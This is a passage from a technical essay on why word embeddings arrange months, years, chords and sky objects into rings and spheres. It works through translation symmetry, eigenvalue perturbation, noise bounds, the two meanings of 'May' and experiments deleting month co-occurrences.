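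In Bach, the leading plane has h = 5, so a semitone is a step of 150 degrees and C major is almost opposite C-sharp major. A fifth is seven semitones, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours. The order around the circle is therefore C, G, D, A and so on, the circle of fifths. The predicted and measured vectors have an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords.

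Transposition symmetry holds whether the twelve roots are ordered by semitones or by fifths, so the co-occurrence counts must be why h = 5 leads. Among the major chords, a pair d semitones apart contributes C(d) × cos(30hd°) to the eigenvalue. For a fifth, the cosine is 0.87 at h = 5 and −0.87 at h = 1; for a semitone, the signs are reversed. Bach uses chords a fifth apart together much more often than chords a semitone apart, which raises the eigenvalue at h = 5 and lowers it at h = 1. Music that moved mainly by semitones could have the same symmetry but a leading circle in the order C, C-sharp, D.

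The next two planes have h = 2 and h = 3, with cosines of 0.94 and 0.80. The sequence 5, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 3 when one counts in fifths, because moving by a fifth produces rotations of 30, 60 and 90 degrees in the three planes, ignoring direction. So the slowest wave comes first, as it does for the months, if one measures distance along the circle of fifths.

*Chord Embeddings* (2021) had already found the circle of fifths by training word2vec on the chords of popular songs. The circle also appears in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. Storan and colleagues report a cosine of 0.91 there, though they picked the layer for its strong h = 5 pattern.

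Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026), in *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, changed the symmetry of the data directly. They trained word2vec-style embeddings on chords from Beethoven's piano sonatas and, separately, from Beatles songs. One version used the original sequences, and the other added copies in all twelve keys, which makes transposition symmetry exact. With the copies, the major and minor chords of both collections followed the circle of fifths perfectly. Without them, the order was nearly right for Beethoven, perfect for the Beatles' major chords and noticeably worse for the Beatles' minor chords.

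Shuffling the Beethoven chords within each sequence preserved the order by fifths, but shuffling them across the whole corpus destroyed most of the tonal structure. The geometry therefore depends mainly on which chords appear in the same passage.

### The general rule

Storan and colleagues prove one theorem that covers the months and the chords, and a version of it for the sphere. The theorem concerns a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as shifts of the calendar. If no operation in the group changes M*, and exactly one operation turns any given word into any other, then the modes are matrix elements of the group's irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation, so that combining two operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks.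 For the months, the matrices are single complex numbers, e^{2πikm/12} for a shift of m months. For the chords, the important ones are 2-by-2 rotations and reflections. For the sphere, they have 2ℓ + 1 rows, and only one column of each matters, because many rotations take one point to another. The symmetry determines these matrices, but the eigenvalues depend on the text, as do details such as the angle between the major and minor circles when the matrices are larger than 1-by-1.

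The mathematics predates its use for words. *Stationary Kernels and Gaussian Processes on Lie Groups and their Homogeneous Spaces* (2022) gives the corresponding result for random functions and traces it to work by Yaglom in 1961. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to categories in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree. Co-occurrence there falls quickly with distance along the branches.

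## How unequal words distort the ring

In the table that Storan and colleagues computed from text8, the two eigenvalues of the basic circle are 2.17 and 1.59. Exact translation symmetry would make them equal. Words also differ in ways unrelated to their place in the calendar. For example, May is spelled like a common verb, and some years fall during a war. The effect on the embeddings depends on how these differences are arranged around the ring.

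### From a circle to an ellipse

The four seasons from the earlier example, with C(0) = 1, C(1) = 0.5 and C(2) = 0.2, formed a square. The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both had the eigenvalue 0.8. Suppose that spring and autumn co-occur with themselves more than the average season, at 1.2, and summer and winter less, at 0.8. The table is then no longer circulant. The first pattern's eigenvalue rises to 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, and the second's falls to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Spring and autumn move out to 0.71 from the centre, summer and winter move in to 0.55, and the square becomes a rhombus.

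The table for any ring can be written as a circulant matrix plus a disturbance E, which contains everything that distance does not explain. Let c and s be the cosine and sine waves with wavenumber k, scaled to length one, so that their entries are proportional to cos(kθ_i) and sin(kθ_i), where θ_i = 2πi/n is the angle of concept i on the ring. Every mixture of c and s is an eigenvector of the circulant part with the same eigenvalue λ_k, so E alone, however small, determines which two mixtures are eigenvectors of the full table.

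If E is small compared with the spectral gap around λ_k, its leakage into other waves hardly changes the eigenvalues, and only a 2 × 2 block matters:

| | c | s |
|---|---|---|
| c | cᵀEc | cᵀEs |
| s | cᵀEs | sᵀEs |

Here cᵀEs stands for the sum of c(i) × E_ij × s(j) over all i and j. A symmetric 2 × 2 table with A and B on the diagonal and D off it has the eigenvalues (A + B)/2 ± ½√((A − B)² + 4D²). Inserting the waves and using the addition formulas for sine and cosine gives a split of

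2|z|, where z = (1/n) Σ_ij E_ij e^{ik(θ_i + θ_j)}

The average of the two eigenvalues also shifts, by (A + B)/2. This shift is zero if the circulant part consists of the averages at each distance.

When each concept i has its own diagonal excess ε_i and there is no other disturbance, only the terms with i = j remain:

z = (1/n) Σ_i ε_i e^{2ikθ_i}

For the seasons, ε is (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and e^{2iθ} is (1, −1, 1, −1), so z = 0.2 and the eigenvalues are 0.8 ± 0.2, as before.

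The factor e^{2ikθ} selects the part of the unevenness that completes 2k cycles around the ring. For the basic circle of the months (k = 1), this is the twice-yearly part. If ε_i = A cos 2θ_i, the pair splits by exactly A, and the circle becomes an ellipse whose long axis joins the two times of year with the largest excess. The split also fixes the orientation of the sine and cosine, which can rotate freely within their plane when the symmetry is exact.

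A once-yearly unevenness, such as an excess in winter and a deficit in summer, has no first-order effect on the split. It changes the shape in another way, by mixing the k = 1 waves with the k = 2 waves. For ε_i = A cos θ_i, the points in the leading plane become, up to scale,

( cos θ + δ cos 2θ, sin θ + δ sin 2θ ), with δ = A / (2(λ_1 − λ_2))

The ring is then egg-shaped. With the eigenvalues of the worked example (1.95 and 1.00) and A = 0.2, δ is about 0.1. The months with the largest excess lie 10% farther from the centre and are more widely spaced, while the opposite months lie 10% closer and are more tightly spaced.

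For off-diagonal disturbances, θ_i + θ_j is twice the angle of the midpoint between the two months, so the split depends on whether pairs centred on some seasons co-occur more than equally distant pairs centred on others.

These formulas follow from the definitions by standard perturbation theory. Neither they nor the invented examples here and below are findings from the papers on month embeddings.

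Engineers use the same rule for light. In a perfectly round microscopic ring, light waves travelling clockwise and counter-clockwise have the same frequency. *A universal frequency engineering tool for microcavity nonlinear optics* (2020) describes how to separate the two frequencies for a chosen wave with m cycles around the ring. Varying the ring's width 2m times around its circumference splits that pair but not the others, while a uniform change of width only shifts the frequencies. *On the degeneracy of whispering gallery modes* (2023) applies the rule in reverse to a sapphire microwave resonator. The researchers observed which pairs had split and deduced that the defect in the resonator's shape repeats every 60 degrees.

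### The ellipse in text8

The axes of the ellipse are proportional to the square roots of the two eigenvalues. For the basic circle in text8, the axis ratio is √(2.17/1.59), or about 1.17. The k = 2 pair, with eigenvalues of 0.88 and 0.76, has a ratio of about 1.08.

An ellipse with an axis ratio of 1.17 looks much like a circle. The angle at the centre between neighbouring months would range from about 26 degrees near the ends of the long axis to about 35 degrees near the ends of the short one. The stretching changes the direction of each month's vector by only a few degrees, so it explains little of the average 16-degree mismatch between the predicted and measured vectors. The second component has a purity of only 0.86, which suggests that leakage into other waves is a larger cause.

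The split of 0.58 could come from a large seasonal variation in the twelve diagonal entries or a slight one across all 144 entries. If it came from the diagonal alone, the months' co-occurrence with themselves would have to vary by 0.58 above and below its average in a smooth twice-yearly wave, or by about 0.44 if it jumped between two levels. Both are large variations for a quantity that cannot exceed 2. If the variation were spread over the whole table in the form B cos(θ_i + θ_j), the split would be 12B, so B would only have to be about 0.05.

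The split could also be sampling noise. Storan and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate error bars for the eigenvalues. They cut text8 into 40 consecutive segments of about 425,000 words, drew 40 segments at random with replacement, and recomputed the eigenvalues. They repeated this 300 times, and each error bar covers the middle 95% of the results. They plot the bars without listing the numbers, and they do not test whether the pair is really split.

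Even narrow bootstrap error bars would not show whether two eigenvalues truly differ. In *Tie-respecting bootstrap methods for estimating distributions of sets and functions of eigenvalues*, Hall, Lee and colleagues (2009) explain that when two true eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are equal, sampling noise almost always makes one estimate larger than the other. The bootstrap treats the unequal estimates as the true values, so its resamples reproduce a split that may not exist. This false split is about as large as the sampling error and doesn't become negligible relative to it as the sample grows. *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA* (2021) repeats the warning and therefore assumes that the leading eigenvalues are well separated.

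As a remedy, Hall and colleagues propose using the bootstrap to estimate how far the whole matrix could be from the true one. If two neighbouring eigenvalues differ by less than twice that margin, they treat the two as tied and replace both with their average before resampling again.

For the months, it is simpler to bootstrap z instead of the eigenvalues. Because z is a weighted sum of table entries and involves no sorting by size, equal eigenvalues cause no special difficulty. A real twice-yearly unevenness would give z a similar size and angle in most resamples. If the split were noise, the range of resampled values would include zero. Until someone runs such a test, the ellipse in text8 is an observation about one sample of text, and the published intervals don't show that it is a feature of English.

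### Differences that centering removes

Some large departures from symmetry have no effect on the ring. Suppose that each month i has a general tendency b_i to co-occur with months, so that the disturbance is E_ij = b_i + b_j. Centering the embeddings turns each entry of the table into

E_ij − (average of row i) − (average of column j) + (overall average)

If b̄ is the average of the b's, then the row average of b_i + b_j is b_i + b̄, the column average is b_j + b̄, and the overall average is 2b̄. Centering subtracts the row and column averages from b_i + b_j and adds back the overall average, which leaves zero. The centered embeddings therefore still lie on exact circles, even though the uncentered table is not circulant.

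Such an offset arises in PMI if, for example, one month appears unusually often in passages full of dates. Its co-occurrence with every other month might then be 1.2 times the value expected from its frequency and the calendar distance. The logarithm turns this factor into a constant added along that month's row and column. The cancellation is only approximate for M*, because M* levels off towards 2 while PMI keeps growing.

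The cancellation also requires the diagonal entry to include the offset twice, as 2b_i. If a month co-occurs more with every other month but not with itself, centering leaves a deficit of 2b_i on the diagonal. The part of this deficit that cycles twice a year stretches the circle, as described above.

### The two meanings of "May"

The word "may" causes the largest disturbance in the month table. In text8, which is all lower case, it appears 19,115 times, about six times as often as a typical month, because most uses are the verb. Storan and colleagues kept an occurrence only if a digit came before it, two digits came after it, or another month was right next to it. This left 3,129 occurrences (16.4%), a count in line with the other months.

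The effect of the verb is easy to estimate under one assumption, that it appears near month names only as often as chance would predict. Let p be the share of uses that mean the month. Let R be the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence between "may" and another month, and R₀ the ratio that the month uses alone would give. Then R is a weighted average of R₀ and 1, so

R − 1 = p × (R₀ − 1)

With p = 0.164, the excess shrinks about sixfold. M* shrinks by the same factor if the excess is small and by less if it is large. For example, when R₀ = 3, M* is 1 for the month alone and 0.28 with the verb mixed in.

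If verb uses also appear near one another only as often as expected by chance, the excess of "may" with itself is multiplied by p², which makes it about 37 times smaller. For small excesses, the new table is then the old one with May's row and column both multiplied by p. This is the Gram matrix of the old embeddings with May's vector multiplied by p, so May keeps its direction but moves towards the origin, losing five sixths of its length.

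The ring is not centred on this origin, because before centering all months share a coordinate from the constant mode. In the worked example with q = 0.5, that coordinate is 0.5, but May's falls to 0.08 while the others stay the same. Centering then no longer removes the coordinate completely, and the remainder forms a new direction that separates May from the other eleven months. This direction adds about 0.16 to the variance, which is small compared with the basic circle's eigenvalue of 1.95, but it would add about 0.80 if C were higher by 1 at every distance. Adding a constant to C therefore makes an outlier more conspicuous, although it makes no difference when the months are alike.

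The verb "may" would distort the ring less if it never appeared near month names. May's PMI with every other month would then fall by the same amount, log 6.1, and centering would remove most of the change.

Filtering out the verb raised the average cosine between predicted and measured month vectors from 0.90 to 0.96. The average covers twelve months, so a large change in one month would raise it only slightly. If the whole gain came from May, May's own cosine would have risen by about 0.7.

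In the full vocabulary, the vector for "may" is not short, because the verb has strong associations of its own. Oomoto, Oikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Polysemy Detection in Distributed Representation of Word Sense*, trained 200-dimensional word2vec embeddings on another lower-case extract from Wikipedia. The four nearest neighbours of "may" among the common words were "can", "should", "might" and "will". They describe its vector as lying between the auxiliary verbs and the months, closer to the verbs. This agrees with the weighted average above, which holds for any partner word, not only for months.

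Oomoto and colleagues also tested whether embeddings reveal that a word has two meanings. They added the vectors of a word and its four nearest neighbours and divided the length of the sum by the total of the five lengths. The result is 1 if all five vectors point the same way. It was 0.892 for "may", well below its neighbours' values of 0.918 to 0.927, and at least 0.980 for the other eleven months. The test flagged only "may" among the months and missed "march" and "august", probably because the verb and the adjective are rare in an encyclopedia. A second meaning therefore distorts the ring only if it is common enough in the text.

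An alternative to filtering is to leave May out when computing the principal components, as Karkada and colleagues do for their Wikipedia embeddings. The distances among the other eleven months stay the same, and May's separation from them no longer affects the leading components.

A language model can use the surrounding words to tell the two meanings of "May" apart. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B just the name of a month, May was out of place on the ring in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer. Their theory does not cover this correction because it assumes one fixed vector per word.

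### Years of war

Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks in the curve of years to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the two world wars, which weakly break the symmetry in time. If the symmetry were exact, how often two years co-occur would depend only on the interval between them, not on the dates themselves.

Two war years can cause a kink only if they co-occur more, or less, than their frequencies and the interval between them would suggest. Frequent mentions alone are not enough, because M* already divides by how often each year appears. 1940 and 1943 plausibly co-occur more than expected, since an article about the war is likely to mention both.

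The eigenvector equation shows why the effect is local. Each year's coordinate in an eigenvector is a sum of all years' coordinates, weighted by that year's entries in the table and divided by the eigenvalue λ. Suppose the entries among the seven years from 1939 to 1945 are all higher by 0.5. The sum for each of these years then gains 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 times the typical wartime coordinate, so the year's own coordinate grows by a factor of about 1 + 3.5/λ. All other years keep their entries, so their coordinates change much less.

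With the illustrative kernel used earlier for the years (σ = 1), the first four eigenvalues of the 321-by-321 table are about 63, 27, 13 and 8. The war years would then move outwards along these components by roughly 6%, 13%, 27% and 45% of their usual coordinates, so the kink is proportionally larger in the finer waves. Where a wave passes through zero during the war, as the second one nearly does in 1940, the coordinates are so small that enlarging them has little effect, and the curve stays smooth.

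Karkada and colleagues report the kinks without measuring them, so it remains to be checked whether they grow in this way.

### Names in pieces

Language models process text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Splitting text this way can make two names similar for reasons unrelated to how often they co-occur.

Gemma 2 2B processes years one digit at a time, and years with the same final digits show extra similarity. This is compatible with translation symmetry, but not with the assumption that similarity fades smoothly with distance.

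If every pair of years with the same last digit gains an extra similarity h, any pattern that repeats every ten years and sums to zero is an eigenvector of the added matrix. Its eigenvalue is about 32h, because about 32 of the 321 years share each digit. Nine such patterns are independent, and together they place the ten digits at equal distances from one another. The arch of the years therefore gains a second structure, in which each decade passes through the same ten points. With h = 0.2 the eigenvalue is about 6.4, which would put the digit patterns between the fourth slow wave (7.8) and the fifth (5.0). Proposition 4, on reading off the year, assumes that the components run from slow to fast, and this would no longer be true.

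For the US states, the symmetry itself fails because similarity depends on spelling as well as location. Gemma's strongest component separates two-token names from the rest. The disturbance has the form E_ij = h u_i u_j, where u is 1 for a two-token name and 0 otherwise, so it adds one direction to the embeddings. If u overlaps little with the slow waves across the map, those waves remain almost unchanged in the later components, and skipping the first component, as Karkada and colleagues do, recovers them.

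A product can still bend a ring if u varies with position. For example, the four months that end in "-ber" are consecutive. If a model gave every pair of them, and each of them with itself, an extra similarity h, the basic pair would split by about 1.9h, and the ring would stretch along the axis through late autumn. (The months are single tokens in Gemma, so splitting into pieces cannot cause this there.)

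### Uneven spacing

In the cases so far, the table contained something other than distance. With unevenly spaced words, co-occurrence may depend on distance alone, and the eigenvectors are still not exact waves. The shape itself is nevertheless easy to find. On a ring, write the kernel as a sum of cosines, with x and y as the angles of two words:

C(x − y) = Σ_k c_k cos k(x − y) = Σ_k c_k (cos kx cos ky + sin kx sin ky)

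If no c_k is negative, the right-hand side is the inner product of two vectors with coordinates √c_k × (cos kx, sin kx) and √c_k × (cos ky, sin ky), whatever the positions x and y. So every word lies on the same closed curve that evenly spaced words would trace, and uneven spacing only moves the points along it.

The principal components do change, because they follow the spread of the points and crowded regions count for more. If we leave out May, the remaining eleven points on the basic circle have a spread of 4.9 along the direction towards May and 6 at right angles to it, in units of the squared radius. The eigenvalues therefore differ by about 22% although the points are still on a circle, so unequal eigenvalues indicate an ellipse only when the words are evenly spaced.

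The months vary in length from 28 to 31 days, but their midpoints differ from even spacing by only about one degree. The calendar therefore cannot explain the ratio of 1.17 in text8.

Stars and constellations are less evenly spaced, so Storan and colleagues weight each object in inverse proportion to how crowded the sky is around it. They estimate crowding by counting nearby objects with a bell-shaped weight about 20 degrees wide, and they use the inverse weights both in centering and in computing the eigenvectors. Objects in sparse regions then count more, to make up for the empty sky around them, and the patterns come closer to the spherical harmonics of an evenly covered sphere.

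## Why the ring survives noise and the deletion of month pairs

Some errors, such as the distortion from the second meaning of "May", remain however much text one counts. Others are random, because in a finite text two months may appear near each other a few more or a few less times than their long-run rate suggests. Both kinds of error change the eigenvectors, and two standard theorems limit the size of the change. The same theorems help explain a more surprising result. Karkada and colleagues erased the association between every pair of months and still found the months in order on a ring.

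### How far an error can tilt the ring

The measured table is the true table plus an error E. We measure the size of E by its operator norm, ‖E‖, the largest factor by which E can stretch any pattern. When E is symmetric, ‖E‖ equals the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

Weyl's inequality says that no eigenvalue moves by more than the size of the error:

|λ̂_k − λ_k| ≤ ‖E‖

Here λ_k is the k-th largest eigenvalue of the true table and λ̂_k is the k-th largest eigenvalue of the measured one.

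The Davis–Kahan theorem does the same for eigenvectors. Take the plane that a pair of true eigenvectors spans and the plane that the measured pair spans, and let Θ be the largest angle between them. Then

sin Θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ

where δ is the distance from the pair's true eigenvalues to the nearest measured eigenvalue outside the pair. This δ mixes the two tables, which makes it awkward to use. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, therefore prove a version that needs the spectral gap of only one table. For the leading eigenvectors, in the form that *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses, it reads

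sin Θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap

The factor of 2 comes from Weyl's inequality. If the error is smaller than half the gap, at least half the gap remains, so δ is at least gap/2. If the error is larger, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the bound is trivial.

For the months in text8, the gap between the k = 1 pair and the k = 2 pair is 1.59 − 0.88 = 0.71. Either table can be treated as the true one in the theorem, so the measured gap is enough. The bound limits the tilt only if ‖E‖ is below about 0.36, and it keeps the tilt under 30 degrees only if ‖E‖ is below 0.18.

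If the true table is exactly circulant, E contains every departure from symmetry, random or not. The two eigenvalues of the basic circle should then be equal, but they differ by 0.58. By Weyl's inequality, E must therefore have a size of at least 0.29, so Davis–Kahan can at best guarantee a tilt of no more than 55 degrees. The actual tilt is much smaller: the two leading eigenvectors have purities of 0.99 and 0.86, which puts the largest angle between their plane and the k = 1 plane at about 22 degrees. The bound is looser because it covers the worst possible arrangement of errors, and real errors are rarely arranged so badly.

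Random errors alone can be estimated from the counts. If the entries of an n-by-n symmetric table have independent errors with standard deviation s, the norm of E is roughly 2s√n, or 6.9s for twelve months. Chance alone would bring two given months together about 17 times in text8. If months co-occur at three times the chance rate, each entry rests on about 50 pairs. The resulting error in M* is about 0.1, so ‖E‖ is about 0.7 and there is no guarantee at all. At ten times the chance rate there are about 170 pairs. M* is also flatter there, because it levels off towards 2, so its error is only about 0.025. The norm is then about 0.18, just small enough for the guarantee of 30 degrees. (Both figures ignore the window weights, which add a little noise, and the tendency of words to occur in bursts, which adds more.)

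The theorem protects the plane and not the sine and cosine within it, but those can mix freely without changing the ring's shape.

### Why the finer waves go first

The error has the same norm for every wave, but the gaps shrink as k grows. The worked example with q = 0.5 shows how quickly:

| k | Eigenvalue | Gap to the nearest other wave | Largest ‖E‖ that guarantees a tilt below 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
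| 1 | 1.95 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

An error of 0.1 therefore leaves the basic circle recognisable but may scramble everything beyond the saddle. Bach's chords show this pattern, matching the prediction less closely in each successive plane. For the months in text8, the match doesn't decline as clearly, at least over the first two circles.

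Larger families of words are better protected from noise. If the kernel keeps its shape as the number of words n grows, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to n, but the norm of the noise grows only as √n. With twelve months, an error of 0.1 in every entry was too large for the bound to give a useful limit. With the 321 years from 1700 to 2020, the same error has a norm of 3.6, and the first two eigenvalues of the illustrative kernel used earlier are about 63 and 27, so the bound limits the tilt of the first wave to about 12 degrees.

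*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument for analogies such as "king − man + woman = queen". In its model, every word has d yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or plural, and each of the 2^d combinations has one word. The eigenvalues that carry the attributes are proportional to 2^d, while random errors of size σ in the PMI have a norm of about 2σ√(2^d). With eight attributes, and therefore 256 words, an attribute of medium strength has an eigenvalue of about 140, while errors as large as σ = 1 have a norm of only about 32. In simulations, analogies remained accurate even with errors of about this size.

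They did break down when the embeddings had too many dimensions. The eigenvectors that follow the attribute patterns consist of noise, so each further dimension adds more noise, and limiting the number of dimensions filters it out. Korchinski and colleagues estimate that the damage begins at around 2^{d/2}/σ dimensions, which is 16 in this example.

Real text shows signs of a similar division. When Karkada and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of M* for all 25,000 words, most formed a broad bulk with a steep edge, and many others lay well beyond it. They suggest that the eigenvalues outside the bulk carry meaning. They also found that word embeddings with fewer dimensions reflect the geography of the US states more faithfully.

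### More text for the astronomy guides

Noise in the counts might also explain why the four astronomy guides match the predicted celestial sphere less closely than Mistral Large 2 does. The average cosine is 0.55 for the guides and 0.92 for the model.

The guides are a very small sample. They mention sky objects roughly 1,190 times, or about 30 times for each of the 39 objects in the analysis. Two objects with 30 mentions each would fall within each other's 30-word window by chance only 0.4 times on average. Most entries in the table therefore depend on whether a pair turned up once, twice or not at all.

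Storan and colleagues simulated what such a sample would look like if the symmetry were perfect. They fitted a smooth kernel to the books and treated it as the truth, so that co-occurrence depended only on the angle between two objects. They calculated the expected count for each pair from this kernel, then drew the simulated count from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events. They computed M* and its eigenvectors from the simulated counts and scored them the same way as the real ones. They ran the simulation 1,000 times at each of nine corpus sizes, from a quarter of the real size to 128 times as large.

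At the real size, 90% of the simulated scores fell between 0.27 and 0.56. The observed 0.55 is at about the 93rd percentile, so noise alone can explain why the guides score so far below 1. The simulated average reaches the model's 0.92 at 32 to 64 times the real size, or about 4 to 8 million words of stargazing prose. The simulation included 32 and 128 times but not 64, so the upper figure comes from interpolation. Storan and colleagues consider it plausible that a model with 123 billion parameters was trained on that much stargazing prose.

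The simulation shows that sample size could explain the difference, but it does not rule out other explanations. The kernel came from the same few pages as the score, and the researchers had picked these books because their statistics matched the sky. Real text also breaks the symmetry in ways that the simulation leaves out and that more text would not fix. The model's score comes from prompts about neighbouring objects, and co-occurrence counts cannot reproduce the effect of a prompt.

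### Deleting the month pairs

The errors so far were small or scattered, but Karkada and colleagues also introduced a large one deliberately. In the Wikipedia table, they set P_ij = P_i P_j for every pair of months, including each month with itself. This made all 144 entries in the months' block of M* zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered table.

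The months still formed a ring in calendar order, with May again left out of the principal components. The inner products between the month embeddings also came close to the original co-occurrences, although the table no longer contained them.

The paper's abstract describes the deletion as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but the experiment edited the co-occurrence table, not the text. Deleting the sentences would also change how often each month appears near other words.

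Four words are enough to show what happens. Suppose that M* is originally 1 for two words of the same season and −1 for two words of opposite seasons. After the deletion, the table is

| | January | July | ski | beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| July | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| ski | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| beach | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Before the deletion, the table had a single nonzero eigenvalue, 4, and placed January and ski at 1 and July and beach at −1. The damaged table has two nonzero eigenvalues, 3.24 and −1.24. The larger one belongs to the pattern (1, −1, 1.62, −1.62), so a one-dimensional embedding gives

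- January: 0.67
- July: −0.67
- ski: 1.08
- beach: −1.08

January and July are still on opposite sides of the ring. Their inner product is −0.45, compared with −1 in the original table and 0 in the damaged one. January is on the winter side because it co-occurs with "ski" and not with "beach".

The second pattern, with eigenvalue −1.24, corrects the mismatch with the damaged table. It adds 0.45 to the entry for January and July, which brings the total to exactly zero. Proposition 1 therefore gives no reason to expect a ring at full dimension, where the embeddings reproduce every entry of the table, including the 144 zeros. If inner products of embeddings equalled the entries, as the theorem assumes, each month's embedding would have length zero. With 1,000 of a possible 25,000 dimensions, the embeddings have to reproduce the main patterns of the whole vocabulary, which leaves little room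 for a correction that concerns only twelve words.

The theorem's assumption fails here, however, because a table in which January has a zero entry with itself but nonzero entries with other words always has negative eigenvalues. With two vectors per word, the zeros at full dimension are inner products between one month's word vector and another's context vector. The word vectors themselves factorize |M*|, which replaces negative eigenvalues with their absolute values. In the four-word example, this would give the word vectors for January and July an inner product of −0.89. The ring can therefore survive in the word vectors even at full dimension, although the original theorem can't predict this.

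### Reconstructing the calendar from a few other words

If co-occurrence with other words keeps the months in order, a few well-chosen words should be enough. Karkada and colleagues kept only the 22-by-22 part of the table covering the twelve months and ten seasonal words, and again set the block of month pairs to zero. Factorizing this small table put the months in the right order, this time including May.

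A control experiment replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". The months came out in no clear order, even though there were more number words than seasonal words. How often a month appears near a number word such as "seven" has little to do with the season.

To find seasonal words systematically, Karkada and colleagues measured how close each word's embedding is to each of the twelve months. They represented each month by an arrow of length one pointing to its position on a circular calendar. For each word, they scaled the arrows by the word's closeness to each month and added them up. The direction of the sum gives the word's season, and its length gives how seasonal the word is. A winter word produces a long arrow pointing towards winter, while the arrows cancel for a word equally close to all months. The 100 words with the longest summed arrows produced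 a very good reconstruction.

This method uses the month embeddings to pick the helper words, so it isn't a blind search. That is acceptable for testing whether the rest of the vocabulary contains the order of the months at all. Randomly chosen words provide stronger evidence, because they also reduce the error as their number grows, though more slowly and from a higher level. Information about the calendar seems to be spread thinly over much of the vocabulary.

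When the helpers are the most seasonal words, the error falls as 1/√H, where H is the number of helpers, so quadrupling H halves the error. Karkada and colleagues report this rate without deriving it. Averaging independent measurements usually gives the same rate, which suggests treating each helper as a noisy measurement of where every month lies in the year.

In an example without noise, the improvement is faster. Give the four-word table H copies each of "ski" and "beach":

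| Copies of each helper | Leading eigenvalue | Inner product of January and July |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 21.8 | −0.85 |
| 100 | 202 | −0.98 |
| Original table | | −1 |

The shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/H, so an error that shrinks only as 1/√H probably comes from differences between real words rather than from the deleted entries.

### Symmetry from a shared season

The theorem for the ring assumes that co-occurrence depends only on calendar distance. Karkada and colleagues derive this property from the simpler idea that the time of year is a latent variable that influences many words at once. A passage about winter makes "December", "ski" and "snow" more likely and "August" and "beach" less likely, whether or not it names a date.

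Let t be the time of year of a passage, T the length of the year and t_i the time at which word i is most common. The model says that word i occurs at time t with probability

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i))

The function g is the seasonal profile. It is symmetric, averages to zero over the year, peaks at zero and falls steadily towards the opposite side. If g(0) = 0.5, a word is 50% more common at its peak than on average.

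The model also assumes that, once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently of each other. The probability of finding words i and j together is then the product of their probabilities at time t, averaged over the year. Multiplying out gives

P_ij = P_i P_j × average of [ 1 + g(t − t_i) + g(t − t_j) + g(t − t_i) g(t − t_j) ]

The two middle terms average to zero. In the last term, measuring time from t_i instead of from New Year changes nothing, because the average runs over the whole year. The result depends only on the difference Δ = t_i − t_j:

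P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K̃(Δ)), where K̃(Δ) = average over u of g(u) g(u + Δ)

The ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the two words' seasons, a property called translation symmetry. PMI, which is log(1 + K̃), and M* also depend only on this distance. In this account, "January" and "February" co-occur often because both are common in the same kind of passage.

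The function K̃ is the autocorrelation of g, and its Fourier coefficients cannot be negative. To see this, write the profile as a sum of cosines:

g(u) = Σ_k g_k cos(2πku/T), with k = 1, 2, 3, …

There are no sines because g is symmetric, and no constant because it averages to zero. When g(u) is multiplied by g(u + Δ) and averaged over the year, waves with different k cancel, and two waves with the same k leave half a cosine of Δ. This gives

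K̃(Δ) = ½ Σ_k g_k² cos(2πkΔ/T)

Each coefficient is half of a squared number, so it is zero or positive for any profile. A table of K̃ values for seasonal words therefore has no negative eigenvalues.

Squaring also widens the gap between strong and weak waves. If the first wave in the words' seasonal profile is twice as strong as the second, its eigenvalue is four times as large. But the radius of each circle is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so if one factorized K̃ itself, the radii would be proportional to the strengths of the waves.

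The logarithm changes this somewhat. Suppose that g is a single cosine with amplitude 1, the largest amplitude possible without negative probabilities. Then 1 + K̃ = 1 + ½ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two words' seasons, and

log(1 + ½ cos θ) ≈ −0.07 + 0.54 cos θ − 0.07 cos 2θ + 0.01 cos 3θ

The wave with k = 2 now has a negative coefficient, although the profile contained no such wave. Karkada and colleagues mention this effect as one way the model can produce negative eigenvalues like those of real text. In text8, however, the months' k = 2 pair has positive eigenvalues. If the model is right, the months' seasonal profile must be more sharply peaked than a cosine.

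### Why 144 entries make so little difference

Suppose now that N words share this seasonal pattern, with peaks spread evenly over the year. Their PMI table is circulant, so its eigenvectors are the usual waves, and each eigenvalue is a sum of N terms:

μ_k = Σ_j K(t_j) cos(2πkj/N)

where K = log(1 + K̃), the index j runs over the N words and t_j = jT/N. Doubling the number of words doubles the number of terms without changing their typical size, so the eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, and so do the gaps between pairs. The deleted block has twelve rows and twelve columns however large the vocabulary is, so the norm of the error stays fixed. By the Davis–Kahan bound, the tilt of any given wave then shrinks to nothing as N grows.

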